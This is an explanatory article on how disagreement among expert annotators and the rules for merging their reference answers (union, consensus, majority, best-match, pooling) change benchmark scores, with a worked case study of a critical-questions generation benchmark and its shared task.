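# Disagreement among experts in building evaluation sets, and how merging their reference answers changes measured model accuracy

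## How several experts' answers become one reference set, and what that does to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks take little judgment to score because the model only picks a multiple-choice option or computes a whole number. Many others have more open-ended tasks, such as answering a medical question, listing the weak points of an argument, or marking the personal details in a document. To score these, benchmark builders usually ask experts for reference answers and compare the model's output with them.

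A reference answer is an answer that people have written or approved for scoring a model's output. If the model's task is to ask good questions, the reference answer is a question too, called a reference question. The reference set is all the reference answers that a benchmark uses. Some builders ask experts for a rubric instead of a full answer. A rubric is a list of criteria that an answer should meet, and a grader checks each one separately. The grader may be a person, a simple matching program or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output.

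Experts who work on the same item separately often give different answers. The builders then combine those answers into one reference set, a step called consolidation. They can choose among different reasonable rules for doing this, and the same output can score differently under each. Whether the score rises or falls depends on the rule and the metric, so the claim that "merging the experts' answers lowers accuracy" has no definite meaning unless both are specified.

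### Annotation rounds and Cohen's kappa

Annotation is attaching answers, labels or ratings to the items of a dataset. Dataset builders typically write instructions, have a few annotators try them on a small batch, look at where the annotators differ, and rewrite the instructions before starting the main round. Some add or revise references later, as the builders of one benchmark of critical questions did after their first round. In a pilot for *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), search researchers graded how well texts answered ten search queries. They were unsure what separated a relevant text from a highly relevant one, and they struggled with topics from countries they did not know. For the main round, the team gave annotators a search engine for background reading.

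A simple way to measure agreement between two annotators is to calculate the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use a made-up case in which two obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Both say "abnormal" for 6 recordings and "normal" for 11, so they agree on 17 out of 20, or 0.85.

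That figure flatters them a little, since two people who handed out verdicts blindly would also agree some of the time. The first obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the second 45%. If each scattered verdicts at random at those rates, both would say "abnormal" for 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the recordings and both "normal" for 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385. Together that makes 0.52. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance,

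κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

which here gives (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that it could have been, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains the formula. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level and a negative value is worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find it easier to think in disagreements: these two obstetricians disagree about 0.31 times as often as chance would have them do. Cohen's kappa covers two annotators, and researchers with larger groups use relatives of it such as Fleiss' kappa.

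Kappa also depends on the answer scale. Parry and colleagues gave their annotators four grades of relevance, and in the main round kappa between two annotators ranged from 0.19 to 0.27 across groups of queries. When the team merged the four grades into relevant and not relevant, kappa for the same judgments rose to between 0.34 and 0.47.

A high kappa doesn't mean the annotators are right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams for *Data Annotation as Measurement*, and they note that annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. In their terms, agreement is evidence of reliability (whether the measurement would come out the same again) but doesn't establish validity (whether it measures the right thing).

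### Why experts disagree

Two experts can differ because one of them made a mistake, such as skipping a line, clicking the wrong box or lacking a piece of knowledge. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that individual annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. If people disagree with themselves that often, some of the disagreement between two people must be noise, which a second look will usually fix.

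Annotators sometimes disagree because the question is ambiguous. Parry and colleagues used the query "dog day afternoon meaning", and an annotator can't tell whether the searcher wants the film *Dog Day Afternoon* or the phrase. Another query was about the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that come with cerebral palsy. One annotator pictured a person worried about a sibling's future, while the other pictured a reader who already knew the medical definitions and wanted only the link between the two conditions. The second annotator therefore rejected nearly every text. Agreement on that query was close to random, even though both annotators judged the texts properly for the question they had in mind.

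A difference in convention is easy to confuse with a mistake. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examines how annotators label named entities (people, places and organisations) in English, Danish and Bavarian samples. It sorts label disagreements into ambiguous text, annotator error and guideline changes, and finds that guideline changes were the main source. Suppose one version of a guideline counts "Dr" as part of a person's name and the next version doesn't. Annotators following different versions will then disagree on every name with that title, even if none of them makes a mistake.

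The remaining kind of disagreement is the hardest to deal with. Experts understand the question, follow the same convention and make no mistake, but still differ over what matters. Parry and colleagues found a mild case. For a query on whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in Paris proper, both annotators wanted the distance or travel time to the city, and they agreed on what a perfect answer looked like. They disagreed about the partly useful texts. One gave credit for information on the cost of the journey, while the other wanted at least a statement of where the airport is. The same could happen with higher stakes. Two physicians might both give correct advice, but one might put the warning signs first while the other uses the space to explain which tests to skip.

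The share of disagreement that comes from mistakes surely varies by task, but it may be smaller than builders hope. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Taste probably plays a large part in such choices, so the share of error may well be higher among, say, chemists answering chemistry questions.

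Other researchers classify the sources of disagreement differently. Harvey and colleagues list five (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity), while Xu and Jurgens group theirs under the data, the task and the annotators, with a further split between random and systematic variation. The categories are also hard to separate in practice. The assessors in the named-entity study found it hardest to decide whether missing context was a gap in the annotator's knowledge or a fault of the text.

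How builders handle a disagreement should depend on its source. They should correct mistakes, rewrite or drop unclear questions, and choose one convention for everybody when experts have followed different ones. When two judgments are both defensible, there is nothing to correct, and any rule that keeps only one will deny credit to some good answers.

### The consolidation rules

The simplest way to get one reference set from several experts is to keep one expert's answers and ignore the rest. Another is to accept any answer that at least one expert accepts. A stricter builder may require that all the experts, or a majority of them, accept an answer. If the experts produced lists, the builder can combine them into a merged list, which keeps every item that any expert listed. Or the builder can adjudicate, which means settling the disagreement by discussion or by a further expert's decision.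 A reference set that keeps only what several experts accept, or what they settled by adjudication, is a consensus set.

Majority voting is the most popular method because it is easy. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), it is often hard to beat with more complex methods, but it assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and make errors at random. It can also discard a valid minority view. Xu and Jurgens add that the true experts may be in the minority on a complex task.

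Voorhees and Tice (2000), at NIST, the US standards institute, compared several of these rules for the first large evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. They report in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* that assessors had legitimate differences of opinion over whether a response answered the question. A slide from that work, NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)*, lists four combined sets of verdicts: adjudicated, strict majority, union (any assessor accepts) and intersection (all accept). Another 3 to the power of 198 sets were possible by taking a single assessor's verdict for each question. The researchers sampled about 100,000 of these, ranked the systems under each set, and found that the comparison between systems was stable.

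But scores can all move together without changing the ranking. When Parry and colleagues repeated this kind of study for search engines much later, the order of the systems under the new judgments correlated at about 0.88 to 0.90 with the official order, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. The scores, however, mostly fell. Their metric was nDCG@10, which is higher when a system puts the most relevant texts near the top of its first ten results. Consolidation therefore matters less for finding the best system than for measuring how good it is.

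Adjudication seems the most careful of the rules, and a 2026 study shows what it involves. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the free-form responses of ten AI systems differed from experts' answers. The researchers prepared 62 questions in six areas, from mathematics to safety. For each question, a specialist with at least five years of experience drafted a reference answer, and at least two more specialists reviewed it. When the reviewers disagreed, they discussed and revised the answer, repeatedly if necessary, until they all accepted that it contained the essential content of a good response. The team then made the answers more uniform in length and structure. Forty-seven participants compared every system's responses with these references on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each rating r into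 a deviation of (5 − r) / 4, so a 5 means no deviation, a 3 means 50% and a 1 means 100%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated by 47.0% on average, Gemini 3 Flash by 49.4%, and the other eight systems by 77% to 81%. Aledhari and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as error rates, because they measure distance from one validated answer, and a correct response with a different structure or emphasis can be far from it. They also argue that the ratings reflect more than style, since all the references had the same neutral style, yet the gap between the two best systems and the rest ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points depending on the question. That variation is evidence against a uniform penalty for writing differently. It is weaker evidence against an effect of the experts' choice of content, because the points they chose to include also vary by question. After the experts' discussion,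 each question has one reference answer, and a model gets no credit for points that a reviewer gave up to reach it. Aledhari and colleagues recommend that future studies rate responses against several valid references.

### Pass or fail

The arithmetic is simplest when experts only accept or reject each output. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs. Expert A accepts 70, expert B accepts 60, and both accept 50. Then A alone accepts 20, B alone accepts 10, and neither accepts the remaining 20. The model scores 50 + 20 + 10 = 80% if either expert's approval is enough, and 50% if both must accept.

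The "both" score can never exceed either expert's own score, because it counts only outputs that A and B each accept. Here they agree on accepting 50 outputs. That number could have been as high as 60, if A had accepted everything that B accepted, or as low as 30, because 70 acceptances and 60 acceptances among 100 outputs must overlap on at least 30. Requiring another expert's acceptance as well can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Under the "either" rule, the score is never below the more generous expert's 70%, and adding another expert can never lower it.

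Under majority voting, a model's score can be higher or lower than its score against every individual expert. For example, three experts, A, B and C, might each judge three outputs. If A and B accept the first output, B and C the second, and A and C the third, each expert accepts two of the three, but every output has a majority, so the model scores 100%. If each expert instead accepts only one output, and the other two experts reject it, the model scores 33% against each expert and zero by majority vote.

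The gap between 80% and 50% comes from the 30 outputs on which A and B disagree. For any two experts, the lenient score minus the strict score is the raw rate of disagreement. Kappa doesn't determine this gap. A and B agree on 70% of the outputs and would agree on 54% by chance, so their kappa is 0.35. Two experts who are more generous might each accept 85 outputs, 70 of them in common. They would also agree on 70% of the outputs, and the lenient and strict scores, now 100% and 70%, would still be 30 points apart. But chance agreement would rise to 74.5%, and kappa would fall to −0.18. A reader who wants to know how much the choice of rule could matter on a pass/fail benchmark therefore needs the raw agreement as well as kappa.

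"We required agreement" can also mean that the builder removed the disputed cases from the test, and it isn't always easy to tell from a paper which meaning applies. In the example, removing them leaves 70 outputs, of which both experts accept 50, so the score is 71%, compared with 50% when disputed outputs count as failures.

Removal can also shrink a dataset considerably. Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Consolidation*, asked three crowd workers per question to pick out the sentences that answered it and group those with the same content. Of the 50,000 sentences they began with, 37,588 were put into some group by all three workers. The team kept only these, then discarded the ones that the workers had grouped differently, which left 24,006. The discarded sentences were probably harder on average, since people had trouble with them, in which case a model will score higher on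 the remaining sentences than it would have on the full set.

### Merged lists

When the reference answers are lists, it is harder to guess whether merging them raises or lowers the score. Suppose the task is to ask good questions about an argument. Expert A lists 4 reference questions and expert B lists 5, and 2 of them appear on both lists, so the merged list has 4 + 5 − 2 = 7. A model asks 5 questions. They match 3 of A's questions and 3 of B's, including both shared questions, so the model has found 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 of the 7.

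Two common metrics are coverage and precision. Coverage (also called recall) is the share of reference items that the model's output contains. Precision is the share of the model's output that matches some reference item. Many benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage) and is high only if both are high.

| Reference set | Reference questions | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
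|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's list | 4 | 75% (3 of 4) | 60% (3 of 5) | 67% |
| Expert B's list | 5 | 60% (3 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) | 60% |
| Merged list | 7 | 57% (4 of 7) | 80% (4 of 5) | 67% |
| Consensus set (shared questions only) | 2 | 100% (2 of 2) | 40% (2 of 5) | 57% |

The model asked the same five questions in every row. Merging the experts' answers lowered its coverage below what it had against either expert, raised its precision, and left its F1 level with the better of the two separate results. Even without merging, the choice of which expert to keep (the first two rows) changes F1 by 7 points. Gaps of this order do occur. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026), replacing the reference set of a personal-data benchmark changed F1 by 4.95 points for one fixed output and 2.00 for another.

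Precision can't fall when builders merge lists, because the model still has the same five questions and each has more possible matches. Coverage can rise or fall, because a longer list gives the model more to find as well as more ways to succeed. In the last row, the strict rule raises coverage to 100%, although it lowered the score in the pass/fail example. Strictness reduced the number of model successes in that example, but here it shortens the list of things the model has to find.

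Merging experts' lists can raise a model's coverage as well as lower it. Suppose expert A lists questions a and b, expert B lists b and c, and the model asks a and c. The model has asked one of each expert's two questions, so its coverage is 50% against either expert alone. The merged list is a, b and c, and the model has asked two of the three, so its coverage against that list is 67%.

The merged list is A's list plus the questions that only B thought of, so the model's coverage of it is the average of its coverage of these two parts, weighted by their length. The merged score is lower than the score against A exactly when the model covers a smaller share of B's additions than of A's list. In the first example, the model found 75% of A's four questions but only one of B's three additions, so the merged score was lower. It was also lower than the score against B, because the model found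 60% of B's five questions but only one of A's two additions. In the counterexample, the only addition was c, which the model found, so the score did not drop.

Merging lowers coverage when the model finds mainly the questions that both experts listed. When the builder scores the model against each list separately, a shared question that the model finds counts twice, once against A and once against B. In the merged list it counts only once, while the questions that only one expert listed all remain. This pattern may be the more common one, because questions that two experts think of independently are probably the obvious ones, and models are probably good at finding those. But this is a guess about models and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

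All of this depends on someone judging which of A's questions are the same as B's. Zhou and colleagues compared answers by turning each one into a yes/no question and checking whether the other answer settled it the same way. "Coffee can make you slim down" and "coffee can help with weight loss" pass this test, while "coffee can relieve headache" is a separate answer. Even with instructions and a qualification test, their three workers reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.46 on which sentences belonged together. If the builder in the example had missed the duplicates, the merged list would have had nine entries, the model would have matched six, and its coverage would have been 67% instead of 57%.

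### Scoring against each expert separately

A builder can also keep the experts' answers separate, score the output against each one, and then combine the scores. The two obvious ways to combine them are to take the average or the best score. In the seven-question example, average coverage is 67.5% and best-match coverage is 75%, compared with 57% for the merged list.

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a benchmark with 18 modelling tasks, compares a model's solution with every available top-rated human paper on the task and averages the results, giving each paper equal weight. One task asks whether momentum exists in tennis. Ten of the eleven papers conclude that it does, and the eleventh, which was reproduced as the benchmark's anchor, concludes that it doesn't. A model that agrees with the majority scores 0.909 on this task, and one that agrees with the anchor scores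 0.091. If the anchor were the only reference, the model that agreed with it would get the higher score. According to the benchmark's paper, the difference reflects which valid statistical test a model chose, so averaging still gives a low score to a defensible view, here the minority's instead of the majority's.

Under the best-match rule both models would get full marks, which seems fair in this case. But the rule scores each item against whichever expert's reference the output matches best, so a model can score higher over the whole test than it would against either expert alone. Suppose a model's output scores 80 against A and 40 against B on one item, then 40 against A and 80 against B on the next. Each expert's references give the model an average of 60, but best match gives it 80. The highest of several scores can never be lower than their average, and it tends to rise with every reference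 the builder adds, even if the references differ only by random noise.

This matters most when someone compares the model's score with a human one. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, collected 1,227 photographs from an online forum, each with three critiques written by people, and had models critique the same photographs. They scored each model critique by its closest match among the three human ones. For a human baseline, they compared each human critique with the other two, so it had one fewer chance at a good match. Suppose that any comparison is equally likely to yield 40 or 60, whoever wrote the text. The best of two comparisons averages 55 and the best of three averages 57.5, so the model scores higher without writing better critiques. Several model critiques may also have the same human critique as their best match.

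On one measure, which compares the overall topic of two texts, all nine models beat the human baseline, scoring 0.59 to 0.65 against 0.51. On a stricter measure of shared wording, the best model only tied with the baseline. When LLM judges and two human annotators rated how similar the critiques were in substance, every model averaged between 1.81 and 2.59 out of 5, near "mostly different". Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, and they recomputed everything with stricter matching and a corrected baseline. Their conclusions held, so the uneven comparison can't have produced them. An easy general fix is to give the human and the model the same number of references and let each reference serve as a match only once.

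The argument for best match is that a good answer needs to resemble only one good reference. Extra references can also help good outputs more than bad ones. *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (2023) used ChatGPT to produce additional reference questions and scored candidate questions with BLEU-4, a measure of shared word sequences. The scores of questions that people had judged acceptable rose by 0.227 on average, and those of unacceptable questions by 0.035. Adding references improved agreement with human ratings up to about five references, after which agreement levelled off.

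## A benchmark of critical questions: adding reference questions after the first round

A single reference question is hard to defend when the task is to ask a good question, because there is usually more than one. For *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), researchers hired ten people with experience of running Unix systems, grouped them into pairs, and gave both members of each pair the same 100 technical posts. Each post came with ten candidate questions. The experts marked the best one and any others that would be fine to ask. For about 85% of the posts, both experts accepted more than two of the ten. Even a strict consensus set therefore has several right answers for most posts, and there may be other good questions outside the ten candidates.

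No benchmark of question asking seems to have published scores for the same model outputs against one expert's reference questions and then against the merged questions of several experts. The closest is a benchmark of critical questions whose builders enlarged the reference set after the first round. Research teams had already competed on it, and 32 sets of their outputs have scores from both before and after the enlargement.

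### Where the reference questions came from

A critical question probes whether an argument holds up. If someone argues that you don't need sunscreen because a Dr Smith says so, you could ask whether Smith knows anything about skin, or whether other doctors agree. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) tested whether language models can write such questions. They took 220 passages of real argument from four existing collections, which cover the 2016 US presidential debates, Reddit comments on them, a BBC radio programme about moral issues, and an online discussion of airline rules.

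The builders drew the reference questions from two sources instead of writing them from scratch. Some came from templates in argumentation theory, which sorts arguments into common patterns (such as an appeal to an expert or an analogy) and lists questions to ask about each pattern. The rest came from a language model, Llama-3-70B, which the builders prompted for critical questions about each passage. Together the sources gave about 22 questions per passage, or 4,976 in all.

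Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation then labelled the questions. A question was "useful" if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage, and "unhelpful" if it was valid but unlikely to challenge any of them. It was "invalid" if it couldn't be used to challenge the arguments, for example because its reasoning was wrong or because it would fit any text. Annotators had to justify each rejection, with a short message for "unhelpful" and one of five listed reasons for "invalid". They labelled 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid.

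The labelling guidelines took three rounds to settle. In each round, two specialist annotators labelled 250 questions, and the builders improved the guidelines with the annotators' help. The main labelling began after Cohen's kappa reached 0.54 in the third round. If the third batch had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the annotators would agree on 45% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.54 would mean that they actually agreed on about 75%. They would still have labelled roughly one question in four differently after three rounds of practice. Some of these disagreements wouldn't affect a model's score, because unhelpful and invalid questions both get no credit.

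The rejected questions stayed in the reference set with their labels, so a model's question can fail because it matches one of them. If the set contained only good questions, any match would count as a success.

### From a match to a score

The model writes three questions about each passage. The grader compares each question with the passage's reference questions and copies the label of the most similar one. A question labeled useful gets a third of a point and the other two labels get nothing, so the model's score on each passage is between 0 and 1. If no reference question is similar enough, the model's question has no label, and fully automatic scoring gives it no points.

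In one of the radio passages, for instance, a speaker argues that a form of capitalism failed because it didn't generate sufficient surpluses. Asking how one would define and measure "sufficient surpluses" is useful. Asking how the speaker defines "the developed world" is unhelpful, and asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid. A model that asked all three would score 0.33 on the passage.

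Calvo Figueras and Agerri tried several ways of finding the nearest reference. Of those that worked well, the one needing the least computation was a program that represents each question's meaning as a list of numbers and measures the cosine similarity between lists. It accepts the closest reference if the similarity is above 0.65. Alternatively, an LLM judge reads all the references and picks the one that asks for the same information, if there is one. Agreement with matches made by people was a kappa of 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.45 for the smaller model Gemma 2, and 0.40 for the similarity program. Matching therefore adds a fair amount of noise to that from the journalists' disagreements about labels.

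The builders also asked LLM judges to label each question directly, using the guidelines but no references. No judge got above a kappa of 0.1 with the human labels. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better, but at the time nearly all the information needed for labeling came from the references.

The resulting score is a kind of precision, the share of a model's questions that are useful. It doesn't measure coverage, so a model can ignore most of the references or repeat itself without losing points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score of the 11 models in the paper (56.65), although its questions were among the least varied, and many asked what evidence supports some claim. A metric that rewarded covering the useful references might well have ranked a different model first.

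### Questions that match nothing

For the test set, the builders chose the 34 passages with the most balanced mix of labels and kept the references secret. Those passages had 806 reference questions, of which 43% were useful. About 35% of the questions that two baseline models generated for the test set went unmatched, both with the similarity program and with Claude as the matcher. Calvo Figueras and Agerri checked these unmatched questions by hand and found that most weren't useful, but "almost a 10% still are", which could mean almost a tenth of the unmatched questions or of all the questions the models generated.

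The competition gave a better idea of the size of the problem. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 teams submitted up to three runs each, where a run is one complete set of questions for the test passages. The organisers scored every run with the similarity program. They then labelled the unmatched questions in each team's highest-scoring run themselves, using the journalists' guidelines. A run contains 102 questions, three for each of 34 passages, so one more useful question adds just under a point to its score. The table shows six of the 13 teams, with the last column calculated from the two scores.

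| Team | Automatic score | Score after people labelled the unmatched questions | Useful questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | 50.0 | 67.6 | 18 |
| COGNAC | 61.8 | 62.7 | 1 |
| StateCloud | 47.1 | 59.8 | 13 |
| DayDreamer | 55.9 | 58.8 | 3 |
| Mind_Matrix | 42.2 | 55.9 | 14 |
| Nompt | 29.4 | 38.2 | 9 |

No score could fall at this step, because the unmatched questions had been scored as zero. Across all 13 teams, the organisers found 86 useful questions that the automatic scoring had missed, or 6.5% of all the questions in those runs. The gains were uneven enough to change the ranking. Three teams accounted for 45 of the 86, and ELLIS Alicante rose to first place from sixth, where it had been behind one of the organisers' own baselines.

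This result differs from the studies of search engines and question-answering systems, where changing the expert judgments changed the scores but mostly not the ranking. Those studies compared several people's judgments of the material, whereas the difference here was whether anyone had judged a question at all. Some systems had far more unjudged questions than others.

Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, report that 28% of the winning run's questions were unmatched. That is about 29 questions, of which 18, or about 62%, were useful. But most of the unmatched questions from the baseline models were bad. A builder therefore can't correct for missing references by assuming that a fixed share of unmatched questions is useful.

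COGNAC, which gained only one question, had retrieved similar passages from the public part of the dataset and shown their reference questions to its model as examples. That probably made its questions sound like the hidden references, which helps a lot when a program scores questions by similarity. The organisers think the approach might not carry over to passages about new topics.

Publishing the unmatched share next to each score would be an easy improvement. ELLIS Alicante's automatic result would then be "at least 50%, and at most 78% if all the unmatched questions are useful". That range is wide, but it contains the eventual score of 67.6%.

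### What 1,326 extra references changed

Having labelled one full run per team, the organisers had 13 × 3 × 34 = 1,326 new questions with labels. Calvo Figueras and Agerri added all of them to the test set. In the terms used so far this is a merged list, except that it includes the bad questions as well as the good ones. The total of 2,132 questions works out at 63 per passage, compared with 24 before. (Their paper gives 68.64, which is hard to square with the counts.)

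With the larger reference set, far fewer questions went unmatched, and the automatic methods missed only 5% of the useful ones. As the builders wanted, the automatic scores also agreed better with complete human labelling of the baseline models' questions. Kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.41 with Claude as the matcher and reached 0.48 with the similarity program, but it didn't improve with Gemma 2.

They scored their 11 models only on the enlarged set, but the competition organisers published results for the teams' runs on both the original and enlarged sets. Eleven teams appear in both lists, with 32 runs between them. The outputs, matching program and threshold were the same, and only the references differed. Thirty-one of the 32 runs scored higher with the enlarged set, and the average score rose by 5.8 points.

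Scores rose because a question needs to match only one reference to count. As with precision on any merged list, the score is still out of the same three questions per passage, and each question now has more references it can match. If the metric had been coverage, the same addition would have greatly lowered the maximum score. The original test set had 344 useful references, and the additions brought in another 729. If each of a model's 102 questions could match one reference, the best possible coverage would have dropped from about 30% to under 10%. Many of the 1,073 useful questions surely repeat each other, so a careful builder would remove duplicates first, but the maximum would still have fallen.

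The run that fell was the second of CriticalBrew's three. Its score dropped from 40.2 to 37.25, a net loss of three questions, probably because the reference set includes rejected questions. Suppose a model's question has a similarity of 0.70 to a useful reference, and the builders add an invalid one with a similarity of 0.78. The invalid reference is now the nearest, so the model's question is labelled invalid too. This couldn't happen if the reference set held only useful questions. Such losses aren't necessarily errors, since the closer reference may well give the more accurate label.

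One weakness of the enlarged set is that the organisers labelled only the questions that had gone unmatched. The others seem to have kept the label they inherited from an original reference, because each team's best run gets exactly its official score again on the enlarged set. If a poor question resembled a useful reference at 0.66, just above the threshold, it would now be a useful reference itself, and another poor question could match it while having little in common with anything a journalist approved. How often this happened is unknown. Having the journalists relabel a sample of the 1,326 would be worthwhile.

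### Does pooling favour the systems in the pool?

Building references from competitors' answers is an old method. Organisers of search-engine evaluations can't ask people to read millions of documents, so they collect the top results from every competing system and have assessors judge only those. They call this pooling, and they usually treat anything outside the pool as irrelevant. A system that didn't contribute to the pool may therefore get no credit for finding good documents that no assessor saw.

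Others have used the method to repair a reference set. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) reports that some of the models' apparent mistakes were correct answers missing from the references, and that some reference answers had no proper support in the Wikipedia pages they were supposed to come from. The researchers therefore collected the original answers and those of every system they were testing, and judged all of them themselves. They removed debatable answers from both the references and the systems' outputs before computing any score.

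Judges can also favour a system because they know whose answer they are looking at. *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019) had workers describe who did what in a sentence by writing questions and answers. The researchers merged these annotations with those of a rival dataset, and three of the researchers then selected, corrected and added to the merged list without knowing which side each item came from. Blinding keeps judges from favouring their own side, but it does less to fill gaps in the list, because a question that neither side wrote gets in only if one of the three thinks of it.

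In the critical questions benchmark, runs in the pool have an advantage because each of their questions now has an identical reference question, so none can go unmatched. Calvo Figueras and colleagues warn that the enlarged set, while accurate for these runs, may undervalue the others.

The published scores allow a rough check for bias toward the pooled runs. The 11 pooled runs gained 6.4 points on average when the references were added, and the 21 runs outside the pool gained 5.5. A few very large gains account for the difference, and the median gain is 4.9 points in both groups. However, this check understates any bias. Every run outside the pool came from a team with another run inside it, often with a similar prompt or the same model, so the new references included questions similar to its own. The organisers had also picked each team's run with the best automatic score for the pool,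 which tends to select runs with fewer unmatched questions and less to gain. A better test would remove all of one team's questions from the pool, score that team's runs against what the others contributed, and repeat this for each team.

COGNAC's three runs show what can go wrong when scores on the original references determine which new references are added. The runs scored 61.8, 57.8 and 60.8 on the original set, so the organisers labelled the first. On the enlarged set they scored 62.75, 65.69 and 64.71. The first run now scored lowest, even though it was the only one that couldn't lose points to missing references.

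A pool bias may have been present from the beginning, since Llama-3-70B wrote many of the original references. Favero and colleagues compared several small models on 79 of the public passages. For a later and smaller Llama model, 53.2% of questions were useful and 33.8% were unmatched. For Google's Gemma 2, 46.4% were useful and 42.6% were unmatched. If we set the unmatched questions aside, 80% of Llama's remaining questions were useful and 81% of Gemma's, so the whole difference comes from how often each model's questions resembled a reference. Gemma's unmatched questions may have been worse, or the Llama model's questions may have matched more easily because another Llama model wrote some of the references. We can't tell which from these figures.

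The problem probably gets worse as models improve. StateCloud's team found that models trained to reason at length before answering produced many more unmatched questions than general-purpose models did. Calvo Figueras and colleagues hypothesize that such models may be asking new and useful questions that the references don't include. A pool of questions from early 2025 will suit models from that time, but anyone who scores a much later model on it should label the unmatched questions by hand before concluding that the model is bad at the task.

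### One person's questions scored against another's

An earlier benchmark did measure how well one expert scores against the reference questions of others. In *Can Language Models Employ the Socratic Method?*, Al-Hossami, Bunescu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tutor beginners in programming by asking questions instead of giving away the fix. Suppose a student's function for computing factorials always returns 0 because its loop starts by multiplying by 0. A tutor might ask the student to go through the code line by line for n = 1, ask for the first value of the loop variable, or give a stronger hint by asking what the loop's range command does. The best question depends on the student, and the researchers argue that a tutor can't know enough about the student to identify it. They therefore asked ten contributors with teaching experience to write, at each turn of a conversation,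 every distinct piece of guidance that could help.

To see how complete the lists were, they asked one contributor to write guidance for five conversations (24 turns) that others had already finished, without seeing the others' guidance. Measured against the others' references, the contributor had a precision of 77.4%, a coverage of 46.1% and an F1 of 57.8%. An experienced tutor who was trying to list everything thus came up with less than half of what colleagues had listed. This is a small sample, but it is a useful warning about coverage scores on tasks like this, because a model with a coverage of 46% could be doing as well as a qualified human. The best model in the paper had a lower F1 than the contributor, and the gap between them was largest in precision.

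The references had gaps too. About 82% of the contributor's correct suggestions were equivalent to something already on the lists, which implies that the other 18% were good suggestions missing from them. These gaps remained even though the researchers had banned analogies to make the possible suggestions easier to list. One contributor had used a vending machine to explain the difference between printing a value and returning it, and a tutor could use too many other analogies to list them all.

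Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, tested whether the scoring method gives high scores to good questions written by a second person. In this task, a model is given a passage and an answer and must write a question with that answer. The standard datasets have one reference question per item. Fluent English speakers wrote new questions for 748 items from one such dataset, SQuAD, following the usual instructions, and the researchers scored them against the originals as if a model had written them. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap in word sequences, the new human questions scored 12.78, compared with 18.06 for questions from GPT-3.5 and 19.53 for those from BART, a much smaller model trained on the dataset.

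The people probably weren't worse at this than BART. When the researchers told the same annotators which words from the passage the original question had used, and asked for another question containing them, the score more than doubled to 27.43. The score therefore depended mostly on guessing the first author's choice of words. On a second dataset, the researchers also tested sentences that reused the reference's vocabulary but weren't questions. These scored higher than the new human questions on all five reference-based metrics they tested.

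Much of this comes from word matching, and a judge that compares meanings would do better. But comparing meanings doesn't help if the second person asks about something else, as with the unmatched third in the critical questions benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues instead dropped the references and had a language model check whether the question reads naturally, whether answering it leads to the intended answer, and whether it takes about as many steps as it should. With Claude 3 Haiku as the checker, these scores correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 for the five reference-based metrics. Giving those metrics extra references written by a language model raised the best of them only to 0.44.

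This seems to contradict the result for critical questions, where LLM judges without references were nearly useless, but a difference between the tasks could explain it. A judge can test a question that is supposed to have a particular answer by answering it, but it has no similar test for a question that is supposed to weaken an argument, so it has to use its own criteria for what counts as a weakness.

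### Planting the answer in advance

Some builders avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the model should ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) did this in QuestBench, a set of logic and planning problems that each lack one necessary piece of information. The model is right if it asks for that information, so experts have nothing to disagree about. However, the task no longer resembles tutoring or questioning a politician's argument.

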